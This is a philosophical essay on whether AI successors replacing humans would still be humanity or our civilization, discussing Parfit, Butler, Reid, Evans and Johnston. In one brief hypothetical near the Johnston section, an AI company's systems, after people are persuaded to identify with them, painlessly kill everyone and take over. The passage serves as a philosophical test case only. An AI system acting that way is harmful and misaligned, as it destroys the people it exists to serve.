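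Case 100 is harder to imagine than it seems, because systems that learned from human writing would have inherited a great deal from us. The successors in this case must have worked everything out for themselves. They use none of our languages, have kept none of our records and do not know that we existed. Much of their mathematics matches ours, and is qualitatively identical in places, but only because they discovered the same truths, which is no reason to call the two one tradition. A causal link remains, since people built the first machines, but the successors are still a different civilization. A coral reef that grows on a sunken ship also owes its place to the shipbuilders, and nobody calls the reef a continuation of their work.

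In case 50, half of the judges are AI systems, and the courts apply some principles we would recognise and some that no human lawyer ever thought of. About half of what the schools teach comes from us. People still keep a few of our festivals, along with others whose point they find hard to grasp. Has our civilization survived? Readers could lean either way, and many will want to say "partly", which describes the situation well enough but is neither a yes nor a no.

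If there had to be a yes or a no in every case, there would be a line somewhere, say between case 61 and case 62. Between those two, one more mind in each hundred is artificial and slightly less of the old culture remains. It is hard to believe that our civilization continues in the first and has ended in the second. The steps can also be made as small as one likes. In a world of ten billion minds, neighbouring cases could differ by a single mind, and the end of a civilization would then depend on who held one job. When the spectrum concerns a person, a believer in souls can at least say that the soul departs at that step. Hardly anyone would say this of a civilization. (On some theories of vagueness, the word "civilization" has an exact boundary that no one can find, but then what people don't know is a fact about the word.)

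An international assembly could draw a line at 50, but like the lawyers with the audio system, it would only be deciding how to use words.

Suppose a historian has the complete record of case 50, including who held each post, what they read and believed, which laws they kept, and why they dropped the rest. If someone told her that this is still our civilization, or that it isn't, she would have nothing to correct or add. But if someone told her that the artificial judges were in constant pain, and the record didn't mention it, she would have to add that.

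### Slow changes and rebuilt churches

History could also pass through something like these cases in order, perhaps one every ten years. Nearly everything would carry over from each decade to the next. It would never seem natural to say that the old civilization had just ended, but after a thousand years nothing human would be left.

Parfit distinguishes connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as memories and intentions, and comes in degrees. Continuity carries over from one link of a chain to the next, so it can join two ends that have little or nothing in common. He compares continuity with being a relative. Since Darwin we have known that the birds outside the window are literally our relatives, through an enormous number of small steps, but it would be silly to leave them the same share in a will as our children. Similarly, if one person insisted that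 the last society in the thousand-year history is continuous with ours and another replied that it is hardly connected to ours at all, both would be right and neither would learn anything new.

People who lived through the slow version would probably be more inclined to say "same" than people who lived through a sudden one. Hume noticed this tendency and explained it by the ease with which the mind follows a gradual change. His example of a rebuilt church also bears on AI. When a brick church falls into ruin and the parish rebuilds it in stone to a modern design, people call it the same church because it serves the same parish, even though the materials and form are different. Hume thought they do so more readily because the first church was gone before the second went up, so nobody ever saw both at once.

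If an AI society had taken over human laws and literature while human communities still lived next door, most people would probably count two civilizations. If the humans had died out a century earlier, the same AI society might pass for a continuation of human civilization. Whether the humans are still there is a large difference in what happens, so it should be listed among the facts. Once those facts are settled, whether to count one civilization or two is a matter of description.

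### Does the list already contain the word "human"?

The description of these cases mentions human minds, human culture and what has come down from us. A critic could say that it assumes what is in dispute, as Bishop Joseph Butler said of Locke's account of personal identity.

Parfit used the idea of quasi-memory to answer Butler. If surgeons copied some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, she could trace her apparent memory of a church in Venice to something Paul saw, without assuming that she was Paul. The same idea works for culture. We can say that a later group quasi-inherits a practice if it has the practice because an earlier group had it, through teaching, copying or something similar. Italian merchants quasi-inherited their numerals from Indian mathematicians through Arabic books. We can say this without deciding whether medieval Italy and ancient India belonged to one civilization.

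The word "human" is less of a problem than the critic fears. In the description it refers to organisms with certain bodies and ancestry, which leaves open what civilization they belong to. The list would be circular if it mentioned "our civilization's laws", but it can instead mention laws that certain people wrote down in a certain place and year. It can also leave out comparisons with humans. Sauchelli points out that Bostrom defines superintelligence by how far it exceeds human performance, but the list could record what the successors can do, task by task.

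Values are harder to restate without the word "human". Perhaps nobody can explain what it is to forgive someone without pointing to the way humans do it. If so, descriptions of some attitudes have to mention humans. But whether the successors forgive in that way depends on what goes on in them. Two people could agree about that and still disagree about whether the successors' civilization is ours.

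We also have some choice about what counts as passing something on. A child may learn a lullaby from a parent, a language model may learn it from a web page, and a later machine may decipher it from a disc buried for a million years. Many people would not call the last case inheritance, but they can agree with those who would about how each of the three learned the lullaby.

### Constitutions, decisions and a sense of "we"

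Another objection is that a nation's identity over time doesn't depend on links of this kind. It may depend instead on the nation's rules or on how its members understand themselves.

In *Politics*, Aristotle asks what makes a state remain the same, and thinks it superficial to consider only the place and the inhabitants. The same performers can form a tragic chorus and a comic one, and these are different choruses. He regards a state as a partnership of citizens in a constitution, so it remains the same chiefly when its constitution does, whether or not the inhabitants are the same. Applied literally, this criterion gives AI successors who keep the constitution a stronger claim to be the same state than human revolutionaries who abolish it.

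Jansen (2007), in *The Diachronic Identity of Social Entities*, argues that the identity of states and associations over time can depend on a decision. He starts from the philosopher John Searle's account of social facts, on which a piece of paper is money, or a river is a border, because people collectively accept a rule that it counts as one. People can decide to accept a rule because it serves their goals, whereas they believe things on evidence and cannot do so at will. Jansen concludes that a group can partly determine what will count as its own past, though it also faces outside constraints.

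These facts are mostly just further continuity facts. Adopting a constitution, obeying it and voting to be the heirs of some earlier state are all things that people do and say. A historian with the full record of case 50 already knows whether its inhabitants say "we" when they talk about the moon landing, and whether they have passed a law declaring themselves our continuation. Norms can give an otherwise indeterminate case a true answer, if the people in it accept a rule that covers it. But anyone who knows which rule they accept and what it says can work out that answer from the record alone.

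Lasagni shows how specific such rules can be. On one common view, an organised group stays the same as long as its structure does, so a journal's editorial board survives when a member retires and someone else takes the seat. Lasagni argues that a structure can also restrict who may fill a position, and that the social facts behind the structure limit how far it can change while the group remains the same. This would explain why fans would hardly regard Florence and the Machine as the same band without its singer, Florence Welch, even though its other musicians have changed.

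Someone could argue along these lines that humanity's structure reserves positions such as parent or citizen for human beings. A society with AI systems in those positions would then have a different structure, even if it ran smoothly. Whether the positions are reserved depends on laws, customs and expectations, which belong on the list. For many roles, our customs probably don't cover this, because until recently nobody had a reason to consider it.

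Humanity also has no agreed way to decide things as a group. Jansen notes that states and associations have fixed procedures for accepting things as a group, whereas the members of an informal group can only commit themselves to one another. If everyone alive today resolved that no society without humans would count as theirs, and three centuries later a society without humans resolved that it was ours, there would be no higher authority to choose between the two resolutions. Someone who knew about both resolutions and what followed from each would not be missing a further fact about which was correct.

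Self-understanding does make the question matter more to the inhabitants of case 50. If they come to think of our history as their own, they may keep our libraries open and look after our graves. If they don't, they may clear the land. When they ask whether they are still the same civilization, they are partly deciding what to do. So case 50 has two versions, which differ in how the inhabitants see themselves and in what happens. An observer who knows which version came about would learn nothing more from being told whether the civilization is the same.

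Some people may be asking a stronger question, whether the successors would be our rightful heirs. Two readers of the complete record could still disagree about that, because it is partly a question about who deserves what. Aristotle separated questions of justice from questions of identity when he remarked that whether a state ought to honour its engagements after a change of government is quite another question from whether it is the same state. If "same civilization" means "rightful heir", then the question is not empty, but what remains open is a judgement about justice, which people can make either way while agreeing on everything that happens.

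### Before the facts are in

This applies only to someone who knows all the continuity facts, and nobody does. People who ask today whether AI will replace humanity usually want to know what will happen, like patients who ask whether they are about to die, so it would be a bad mistake to tell them their question is only about words.

They do not know the value of *n*, to begin with, or whether the future will lie anywhere near this line of cases. It might combine a wholly artificial population with a culture full of ours, or a large human population with very little of it. Among the things that they may want to know are these:

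- Will there still be humans, and if so, how many, living how well, and with how much control over what happens to them?
- Which work and which offices will AI systems take over, and could people take them back?
- Will the change be quick or slow, and will it come by agreement, by drift or by force?
- What will the systems have learned from us? If they can describe our values, will they also act on them?
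- Will they keep our records and think of our past as theirs?
- Will anyone now alive still exist, for instance as an uploaded mind?
- Will the systems be conscious, and if they are, will their lives be worth living?

Anyone still alive would eventually learn the answers to most of these questions. The last might stay open longer than the rest, because even a complete account of what the systems did and how their hardware worked might not settle whether any of them ever felt anything.

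## On which accounts of identity does a further fact remain?

Parfit thinks that someone who knew who lived, what they did and what they passed on would know everything about whether AI successors were humanity. Believers in souls disagree, and some philosophers of vagueness reject a different part of his view. It helps to ask separately whether each rival account guarantees that the question has an answer and whether that answer would be a further fact, beyond all the continuity facts, because an account can imply one without the other.

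### Strict and loose identity

The oldest opponents of Reductionism thought that "same" means one thing for persons and another for everything else. In *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), Butler considers a man who swears that the same tree has stood in one place for fifty years. The man does not know whether the tree still contains any of its original particles. He means only that it is the same for the purposes of property and everyday life, which Butler calls a "loose and popular" sense of the word. In the strict, philosophical sense, a thing cannot be the same as something with which it has nothing in common. Butler holds that persons remain the same in the strict sense, so a person's substance cannot change.

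Thomas Reid's essay *Memory* (1785, reissued in modern English in 2006) applies the contrast to groups. We say that an old regiment fought in a battle a century ago, although nobody now in it was alive then. We also call a warship the same after its sails, masts and timbers have been replaced. Reid thinks we do this for convenience, because no language could supply a new name for every state of a changing thing. The changes we say a thing survives differ only in number and degree from those we say destroy it. Reid concludes that questions about whether a body is the same are very often questions about words.

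Reid thinks a person is either perfectly the same or not the same at all, because persons have no parts. If a man's leg were part of his person, then after an amputation the leg would be entitled to some of his estate and liable for some of his debts. A court may have strong or weak evidence about who somebody is, but on Reid's view the person's identity does not come in degrees.

Parfit calls this the Simple View of personal identity and calls the Reductionist alternative the Complex View. The best-known recent defenders of the Simple View are Roderick Chisholm and Richard Swinburne. Swinburne believes in souls, but the view does not require them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Roderick Chisholm* records that Chisholm once considered the idea that each person might be a tiny material object. Baker's *Selfless Persons* (2015) argues that there are no selves but that each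 person essentially has a first-person perspective. She thinks nobody can explain, without circularity, what makes a later perspective the same as an earlier one.

The evidence for the Simple View is mostly personal. Reid remembers a conversation from twenty years before, and he remembers that he took part in it, not merely that somebody did. Butler says that when he compares himself now with himself twenty years ago, he sees that they are the same self as directly as he sees that two triangles are alike. Swinburne also argues from duplication. *Swinburne's defense of dualism* (Speaks 2006) describes this argument as his main objection to theories based on the brain or on memory and character. Such theories seem to allow that two later people could both qualify as the original, as in My Division. Two people cannot both be one person, so Swinburne looks for a different account of identity.

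These reasons do not apply to humanity. A civilization has parts, and its parts do have estates and debts. Nobody remembers having been a civilization. Civilizations can also divide. When the Roman Empire split into eastern and western halves, each had a claim to be Rome, but hardly anyone concludes that Rome contained something indivisible that must have gone to only one half. If human settlers continued our way of life on Mars while AI systems continued it on Earth, we could describe the split in the same way.

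Butler and Reid can therefore accept a further fact about the identity of each person but not about that of humanity, which they can treat like a regiment. In Butler's strict sense, the humanity of 2300 will not be the same as ours even if AI never succeeds us, because none of today's members will be left. In the loose sense, whether AI successors would be humanity depends on why someone is asking. A court deciding who inherits a library and a biologist counting species could reasonably give different answers.

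The Simple View makes a much larger difference to personal survival. Suppose that in 2150 machines scan every living person, destroy the bodies and run the minds on computers. The next morning, ten billion uploads report feeling well. On the Simple View, whether each person survived is a further fact, which scans and reports may not reveal. If so, all three of Parfit's claims fail for persons: the question has an answer, someone who knew all the continuity facts could still not know that answer, and surviving and being replaced are different possibilities. If "humanity" means all of us added together, as Sauchelli assumes, then whether humanity survived also depends on these facts.

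AI systems that are not copies of anyone raise fewer such questions. On most versions of the Simple View they would just be new persons, if they were persons at all.

Noonan, in *The complex and simple views of personal identity*, reports an argument that Parfit's phrase "further fact" does not capture the Simple View, because a thing's identity with itself never consists in a further fact, whether the thing is a person or a ship. He suggests a definition without the phrase, on which the Complex View says that a person who exists at two times must meet some informative condition, such as having the right links of memory between those times. The Simple View says there is no such condition, except for conditions about the identity of something else, such as a soul.

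By this test, Swinburne's own theory is a version of the Complex View. He gives conditions for a soul to last, sameness of form and continuity of immaterial stuff, and Noonan compares this with the theory that a person goes wherever their brain goes. But the label makes little difference to the case of the uploads, because a record of bodies, memories and behaviour would leave out where the souls went either way.

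### Souls and God-given natures

Many religious people believe that being human requires a soul, or a nature that God gives. Butler, who became a bishop, cared about identity because he thought the most important question anyone can ask is whether we will live after death. He complained that Locke's followers had explained identity in a way that meant the answer did not matter to the people asking. If the person in heaven is only someone like me, I have no personal stake in whether that person gets there.

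The Catholic Church teaches that God creates each human soul directly. People who accept this already think that a new human being requires more than a living human body. They have no obvious reason to deny that God could give a soul to a system that engineers built, since the engineers would not have to make the soul any more than parents do. They also have no obvious reason to expect that God would. On this view, two AI systems could be exactly alike in their circuits, memories and behaviour while only one of them had a soul.

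On such an account, the question of whether each successor belongs to humanity could have a real but hidden answer. A historian with the complete record of case 50, in which half the minds are artificial, would not know how many of the artificial judges had souls. If she found out, she would learn something about the judges, not just about a word. So all three of Parfit's claims would fail for membership in humanity, as they do for personal survival on the Simple View.

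But having a soul might not be enough to make a machine human. Christians who believe in angels already believe in persons who are not human beings. If being human takes a soul joined to a human body, then an artificial system with a soul would be a new kind of person, and anyone could tell from its hardware that it was not human. If the right kind of soul is enough, then the system could be human and nobody would be able to tell. Believers would have to decide which of these they meant before they could use the hidden fact about its soul to determine whether the system was human.

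If a soul can leave one body and enter another, even the successors in case 100, who inherited nothing from us, could have the souls of people who died centuries earlier. They would then *be* those people, with no memory of it. Most Christians reject reincarnation on doctrinal grounds, but no list of cultural and psychological links could rule it out.

Parfit's evidence against souls was that memory and character depend on the brain. That counts against a soul that carries a person's memories and character. But Noonan points out that Swinburne's souls can have their psychology completely replaced. Evidence about brains cannot count against a soul like that, because the soul would not show up in anything a person remembered or did. For the same reason, nothing that AI successors said or did could show that they had such souls. Anyone who believed they did would have to rely on revelation or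 a religious authority.

Religion could even supply an answer about a whole people. Jews and Christians believe that God made promises to Abraham and his descendants, and a believer could ask whether AI successors would inherit promises God made to humanity. No human institution has the authority to settle whether a society without humans is our heir, but a believer may think that God does. God's decision would then be a fact that human records might not contain. Someone who knew both the records and the decision would again have nothing left to find out.

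### Boundaries that nobody can find

Some philosophers of vagueness believe that the question about AI successors always has an answer, without believing in anything like a soul. Parfit says little about vagueness, and *Death by Redescription* (2022) finds a gap in his argument there. It points out that he says identity is indeterminate when questions about it are empty, but philosophers usually attribute the indeterminacy in puzzles like his spectra to vagueness.

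Timothy Williamson summarises epistemicism, the best-known theory of this kind, in *Précis of "Vagueness"*. On this theory, a vague statement about a borderline case is either true or false, but we cannot know which. One advantage is that ordinary logic, in which every statement is true or false, needs no exceptions. *Can vagueness cut out at any order* describes the view in terms of language, as the claim that there is exactly one correct sharp interpretation of all our words, even though nobody can say exactly what it is.

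Williamson explains our ignorance by the way words get their meanings. The boundary of "thin" depends on how millions of people use the word, and slightly different usage would have moved it slightly without anyone noticing. So a person who guessed the boundary correctly would have been lucky and would not have known where it was.

For the hundred and one civilizations, this means there is a last case in which the society is still our civilization. Suppose it is case 61. The only thing nobody can find out is where the English word "civilization" stops applying. French speakers might use their word slightly differently, so that its last case was 58. Then the society in case 60 would count as our civilization in English but not in French, and this difference would make nobody living in it better or worse off.

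Epistemicism implies that the question has an answer, but it adds no further fact about the successors. Williamson holds that if two situations are alike in every respect we could describe precisely, they must also be alike in who is thin. Likewise, they should be alike in whether the successors are humanity. Of Parfit's three claims, epistemicism casts doubt only on the claim that the question has no answer.

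Parfit overlooks epistemicism in his reply to Brueckner, where he writes that he does not see how a Reductionist can plausibly hold that personal identity is always determinate, because it would then have to involve "some special further fact", such as a Cartesian Ego. For an epistemicist, ordinary logic and the way people use words are enough to make the answer determinate. Many philosophers find it incredible that usage could fix such exact lines, and they may be right, but an exact line would not by itself show that there are souls.

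Brueckner suggested that Parfit give up indeterminacy and say that the replica on Mars is definitely the traveller, so that a nervous traveller who cannot stop asking "Am I about to die?" would have an answer. Parfit replies that nothing is gained by making a claim that is untrue or, at best, very controversial. He is equally wary of alarming answers, which is one reason he will not call "neither" the true answer in My Division. He says that most of us are still drawn to the idea of a deep further fact, and that calling "neither" true would suggest that this fact is missing.

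The same thing could easily happen with AI successors. Someone who hears that they would "definitely not be humanity" may think that the future would lack something besides the people, customs and projects that had gone. In a 1971 article, Parfit admits that he cannot disprove the belief that such questions must have answers, but suggests one cause of it. We may be projecting our emotions, so that what feels like puzzlement about a further fact is really "the bafflement of our concern". People have many reasons to be anxious about being replaced, and that anxiety may make it seem that there is a further fact to find out.

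### Evans's proof

In a one-page article, Evans (1978), in *Can There Be Vague Objects?*, sets out a proof that seems to show that identity can never be indeterminate. Let *a* be our civilization and *b* the civilization of case 50, and let the symbol ∇ mean "it is indeterminate whether". The proof then runs:

1. ∇(*a* = *b*). It is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*. Evans assumes this in order to refute it.
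2. λ*x*[∇(*x* = *a*)]*b*. So *b* has a certain property, that of being such that it is indeterminate whether it is *a*.
3. ¬∇(*a* = *a*). It is not indeterminate whether *a* is *a*.
4. ¬λ*x*[∇(*x* = *a*)]*a*. So *a* does not have the property that *b* has.
5. ¬(*a* = *b*). So *a* is not *b*. This follows by Leibniz's Law, which says that if *a* and *b* are one thing, then whatever is true of one is true of the other.

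The proof assumes that the question has no answer and concludes that the answer is "no". If it worked for every borderline case in the spectrum, the last case with a definite yes would be right next to a case whose answer was no, so civilizations would have sharp boundaries. If it were merely doubtful whether AI successors were our civilization, logic alone would show that they were not. The same reasoning would settle every doubtful question about the identity of clubs and audio systems, which is a reason to be suspicious of the proof.

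The five lines do not quite reach a contradiction, because line 5 is only that *a* is not *b*, not that *a* is definitely not *b*. Evans adds that if "definitely" obeys a logic as strong as S5, we can put "definitely" in front of the earlier lines and conclude that *a* is definitely not *b*, which contradicts line 1. But S5 implies that whenever something is not definite, it is definitely not definite, and this rules out borderline cases of borderline cases. Parfit accepts such cases, so he has a reason to reject the stronger version of the proof.

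The standard reply is that the proof goes wrong between lines 1 and 2 when the names are imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) gives the example of a club that changes its rules, members and location over many years. The early club is called the Identity Club and the late one the Constitution Club. "The Identity Club is the Constitution Club" may be neither definitely true nor definitely false, because one of the names does not refer to exactly one thing. Once we choose exactly one thing for each name to refer to, the sentence is either definitely true or definitely false.

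"Our civilization" is at least as imprecise. It could refer to something that lasts as long as humans hold half of the offices, or to something that lasts as long as they hold a third. In case 60, humans hold 40 per cent, so the first has ended and the second has not. Nobody has ever had to choose between these meanings. Line 2 wrongly assumes that there is a single thing, *a*, to which *b* is indeterminately identical.

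David Lewis thought many readers had missed the point of Evans's article. According to a University of Manchester commentary on Lewis's letters, he took the argument to support the view that vagueness lies in language. Evans does begin by questioning the idea that the world might be vague. On this reading, the proof helps Parfit, who claims that people are only choosing between descriptions. If identity between things is always definite, any indefiniteness must come from our words.

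Some philosophers think the world itself is vague. Mount Everest seems to have no exact edge, and it would have none even if there were no words. Philosophers who believe in vague objects reject various steps of the proof. They may say, for instance, that two things can fail to be definitely identical without being definitely distinct. In *That There Might Be Vague Objects (So Far as Concerns Logic)*, Heck finds little agreement about the argument, or even about what is in dispute. If civilizations are vague objects, then Parfit is right that the question about case 50 has no answer, but calling it merely a question about words would be misleading. Still, we can know that Everest has no exact edge from how the rock slopes, and we could presumably know that a civilization has no exact end from who lived in it and what they did.

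The proof is harder to escape for people who believe in souls. Noonan imagines a case in which the only thing unclear is whether the later body has the same soul as the earlier one. Each body has exactly one soul, so "the earlier soul" and "the later soul" are both precise names. Any indeterminacy would have to be in identity itself, which Evans's proof is meant to exclude. Noonan leaves it open whether the Simple View therefore guarantees an answer, and according to *Parfit on Division*, there is no reason why every opponent of Reductionism must deny indeterminacy. But anyone who believes in indivisible souls and accepts the proof must think that each of the ten billion uploads either is or is not the person who was scanned.

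### Could people make AI successors their own?

On some accounts, whether we survive depends partly on whom we care about. In his 2010 book *Surviving Death*, the philosopher Mark Johnston compares persons to Proteus, the shape-changing god, because he thinks our dispositions help determine what we can survive. The most important of these is identification. As Baker quotes him, to identify with someone is to be disposed to take that person's future interests as "default starting points in our practical reasoning". Most people identify in this way with one future human being, the one they think of as their future self. Someone with what Johnston calls a good will identifies with everyone, giving the legitimate interests of any present or future individual the same weight as their own. Johnston concludes that such a person literally survives death by living on in the people who come afterwards.

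Johnston's argument is about individuals, but we could try to extend it to humanity. Suppose people come to plan around the interests of future AI systems as parents plan around a child's. They save and give things up for these systems, and count harm to them as a reason not to act. Would the systems then be humanity?

This account does not guarantee an answer, because people can identify with someone more or less strongly. It also adds no further fact, because dispositions to save and give things up are psychological facts already on the list. But it differs from passing a law that declares AI systems to be our heirs, because a parliament can do that without anybody caring what happens to those systems.

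The extension has a problem, because humanity does not have one set of dispositions. Suppose two neighbours die on the same day, and only one of them had identified with the AI successors. On the extended account, that neighbour lives on in the successors and the other is dead, although both leave behind the same world. If half of all people were like the first neighbour, we could say that humanity had half survived, but we would only be describing what people had cared about before they died.

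Baker makes a related objection to Johnston, arguing that people cannot count others' interests as much as their own unless they can think of themselves in the first person. The good will Johnston describes therefore seems to depend on first-person facts that his impersonal picture of reality leaves out. Whether or not this defeats his theory of persons, only humanity's individual members think of themselves in the first person, so "humanity identifies with its successors" can only mean that many people identify with them.

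The good will Johnston describes is also too broad to pick out humanity's successors. It extends to any individual with legitimate interests, so it would make intelligent aliens part of humanity, as the psychological approach seemed to do. It may also be too narrow, because an AI system without interests would give people nothing to identify with, however closely it copied human life.

This account also seems to make survival too easy. Suppose a company spends fifty years persuading everyone to identify with its AI systems, and people become deeply and sincerely attached to them. The systems then kill everyone painlessly and take over. If identification is enough for survival, everyone survived because of the campaign. A reader who thinks those people did not survive does not believe that identification is enough.

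## If there is no further fact, can the answer still matter?

Dorr's sea captain knows about every plank the sailors have replaced, and still wants the ship to be the same one. Similarly, people could accept that someone with the complete record of AI successors would have nothing left to find out, and still think it would be terrible if the successors were not humanity.

Parfit thought concern of this kind was misplaced. In his 1971 article, he attacks the belief that we cannot settle important questions about survival, memory and responsibility unless questions about identity have answers. He goes further in his 1995 essay, arguing that even when a question about identity has an answer, the answer is never important in itself.

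### The Argument from Below

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's identity over time just consists in other facts, such as bodily and psychological continuity.
2. When a fact just consists in others, any rational or moral importance must belong to those others.
3. Therefore, identity over time has no rational or moral importance of its own. Only the facts that make it up can matter.

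Mark Johnston, who rejects this reasoning, named it the Argument from Below, because it finds importance only in the lower-level facts.

Parfit's example is a patient with brain damage who is irreversibly unconscious but whose heart and other organs still work. She is alive, but on a Reductionist view, her being alive just consists in her organs working. So Parfit asks whether it is good for her, or for anybody else, that her organs go on working. If it isn't, he concludes, it does not matter that she is alive.

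Some people ask in a living will for doctors to stop their hearts if they will never feel anything again, and Parfit thinks doctors should do so. An opponent could reply that the patient is still alive, so stopping her heart would be killing her, and killing is always wrong except in self-defence. Parfit thinks this reply relies too much on the word "kill". He and his opponent both know that her heart is beating and that she will never feel anything again, and they learn nothing more about her by calling the act killing.

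Parfit applies the same test to survival. A partly paralysed man has an identical twin who is dying of a brain disease, and surgeons could graft the man's head onto his brother's body. People who believe that a person lasts exactly as long as their body must say that the paralysed man would die, and that the person who woke up would be his brother, wrongly believing himself to be the other twin. But on their view, this death would consist only in the man's getting a new body below the neck. If they thought he survived, they would call the operation a very large transplant, like getting a new heart and new kidneys at once. Parfit thinks the man should accept the operation whichever view is right.

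The argument implies that any importance lies in the lower-level facts, but not how much they matter. In ordinary survival, Parfit concludes that the psychological links matter. Ehring argues in *What Matters in Survival* (2021) that Parfit should have gone further, because no relation to a future person gives anyone a basic reason for special concern.

### The Argument from Above

Johnston thinks that a fact that is trivial in itself can matter because of the larger fact it helps make up. The survival of a particular brain may not matter in itself. But if my survival matters, and I survive only if that brain does, then the brain's survival matters too. Johnston calls this an Argument from Above. He thinks Parfit's questions about organs and torsos are misleading because, in answering them, we judge the parts while ignoring what they add up to.

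Parfit replies that, by the same reasoning, the unconscious patient should have hoped before her injury that her heart would keep beating for as long as possible, since it is good to be alive. He thinks anyone who reasons this way treats language as more important than reality. They admit that the heartbeat does not matter in itself, but then say it matters because it allows us to use the word "alive".

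Johnston also objects to the second premise. Suppose that everything is physical, so that all facts consist in facts about fundamental particles. It does not matter in itself where any electron goes. If only the lowest-level facts can matter, nothing matters, including pain and love. Johnston finds this conclusion absurd and infers that the premise is false.

Parfit answers by narrowing the premise to say only that if a fact is merely conceptual, relative to certain others, it cannot be important in itself. This premise applies only where the relation between the facts is close and partly conceptual, so that someone who knows the lower-level facts and understands the words can work out the higher-level fact. Facts about particles are not related to facts about people in this way. Parfit requires the same relation for empty questions.

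Parfit illustrates the difference with two questions about pain. A patient who asks a doctor whether a treatment will hurt wants to know what will happen. Suppose instead that Parfit is about to cross the English Channel and knows that he will be seasick, as he always is. If he asks whether he will be in pain, he is asking only whether seasickness counts as pain. Whether the treatment will hurt matters, and so does Parfit's seasickness, but it does not matter whether "pain" is a correct name for seasickness.

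### Is the relation really conceptual?

Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, thinks this reply fails. He takes up Johnston's rejoinder that nobody can discover the truth of Reductionism just by thinking about concepts. Parfit himself rejects souls partly because there is no good evidence of reincarnation. If it takes evidence to show that personal identity consists in the continuities, the relation between identity and the continuities is not merely conceptual, and the narrower premise does not apply.

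Parfit has a possible answer to this rejoinder. He says that someone who knows the continuities and has no false beliefs about what persons are can work out the facts about persons. What they know can include the evidence against souls, and then they only have to apply the concept of a person. Even if this answer fails, the rejoinder has much less force against an argument about humanity, because nobody needs evidence about reincarnation to learn that the history of France consists in what people did.

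Hidalgo prefers a more radical response, drawn from the philosopher Mark Siderits's interpretation of Buddhist thought. On this view, nothing made of parts is ultimately real. Persons are useful fictions, and it is only conventionally true that they exist. We should choose conventions for their results, just as we talk of germs rather than humours because it helps us treat disease. The convention that I am the same person as someone next year leads me to look after my health, which prevents suffering. The convention is therefore useful, but identity has no value in itself. The particles objection does not arise, because a Buddhist of this kind denies that anything consists in anything else. The view also does not imply that nothing matters, because feelings such as pain and pleasure are among the simple things that ultimately exist.

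Hidalgo accepts that this defence leaves no room for duties owed to particular people, such as promises and obligations to family, except as useful conventions. He claims only that it handles Johnston's objections better than Parfit does. Applied to humanity, it would turn the question about AI successors into a practical one about whether people and AI systems would suffer less if everyone called the successors humanity.

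Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, argues that anyone can run an argument from below in reverse. Suppose pain turned out to be the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, and that fibres of another kind differed from them only in having a fatty sheath. A sheath on a nerve seems unimportant, but if only the fibres without it produced pain, we would conclude that the sheath mattered. So we can't show that something is trivial just by pointing out that it looks trivial on its own. Kowalczyk claims only that someone who argues from below must give a further reason, not that arguments from above always win.

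The nerve example does not refute Parfit's narrower premise, because someone could know everything about the fibres and still not know which of them hurt. But Kowalczyk also denies that the step from continuities to persons is a matter of language. All the facts about bodies and minds seem compatible with there being no persons who last through time, and words cannot create persons, so something else must connect the continuities to persons. Johnston once defended a similar position, on which facts about persons are ordinary further facts that involve neither souls nor linguistic fictions.

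Someone who said the same about humanity would need to believe in a law, independent of our language, that makes some series of societies, but not others, into one civilization. A historian with the complete record of case 50, in which half the minds are artificial, might then still be missing a fact. It is hard to see how she could discover such a law. Even if she did, she could still ask why it should matter which series of societies the law made into one civilization.

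### One person becomes two

Parfit has another argument against the importance of identity that does not depend on the disputed premise. Suppose that surgeons destroy half of someone's brain and transplant the other half into a new body. People have survived with half a brain, and a person would presumably survive if their whole brain were moved to another body, so Parfit thinks this person would survive too. He compares this with My Division, in which the surgeons transplant both halves into different bodies. The original person has the same relation to each of the two resulting people as to the single survivor in the simpler case. If that relation contains everything that matters when one half survives, it must also do so when both halves survive. But the original person cannot be two people, so identity is lost even though everything that matters is preserved. Parfit concludes that identity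 cannot be what matters.

Parfit compares this to a community where all children are twins and a child whose twin dies suffers psychological damage. People there believe that every child needs a twin. If some couples then had triplets, it would be silly for them to despair because their children had no twins. Each child needs at least one sibling, and these children would have two.

Not everyone accepts the argument. David Lewis proposed that there were two people all along, who shared one body until the operation. He hoped to keep both the common-sense view that identity matters and Parfit's view that psychological continuity does. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit answers that nobody can keep both views. More recently, *The Fission Argument for the Unimportance of Identity Cannot Be Correct* builds on work by Eric Olson to argue that no version of the division argument can yield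 Parfit's conclusion.

The argument applies only to persons. It relies on someone imagining that they will divide and judging whether this is as good as ordinary survival, and a civilization has no self-concern to test in this way. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, doubts that the argument extends even to morality between persons. He accepts, for the sake of argument, Parfit's view of rational concern for one's own future, but denies that it gives us any reason to ignore the boundaries between people when we decide how to treat them. An argument that humanity's identity is unimportant has to start from the lower-level facts that this identity consists in.

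### What each side must show about humanity

On Parfit's view, the mere fact that the word "humanity" fails to apply cannot be a loss. Suppose two people read the complete record of case 50. One says that humanity has survived, and is relieved. The other says that it hasn't, and grieves. If nothing in the record explains the difference in how they feel, they differ only over a word, as when one of two seasick passengers cheers up on hearing that seasickness does not count as pain.

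Replacing humans with AI successors could still be harmful even if there is no further fact about whether the successors are humanity. If people died in terror, or if nobody could read Chinese poetry any more, a full description of what happened would include those losses. They would be just as bad if everybody agreed to call the successors humanity.

To show that the record leaves out nothing worth caring about, Parfit's defenders need a sensible reading of the argument. Builders started Cologne Cathedral in 1248 and finished it in 1880. Much of what is impressive about that may belong to the whole effort rather than to any one day's work. Johnston similarly says that the value of a fact need not be a simple sum of the values of the facts that make it up. Hidalgo illustrates this with a painting that is worth more than its canvas and paint. A civilization could be valuable in the same way,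 through inquiries and traditions that run for centuries. Parfit can agree, because the complete record includes the whole pattern as well as each link in it. But he must deny that qualifying for a certain name makes the pattern more important.

Johnston's side can say that the survival of humanity matters in its own right, and that this makes the links that make it up important too. If human births are part of what keeps humanity in existence, then it matters a great deal whether the next generation has human parents, even though this might otherwise look like a biological detail. Steuwer notes that some nationalists similarly believe that nations matter over and above the individuals in them.

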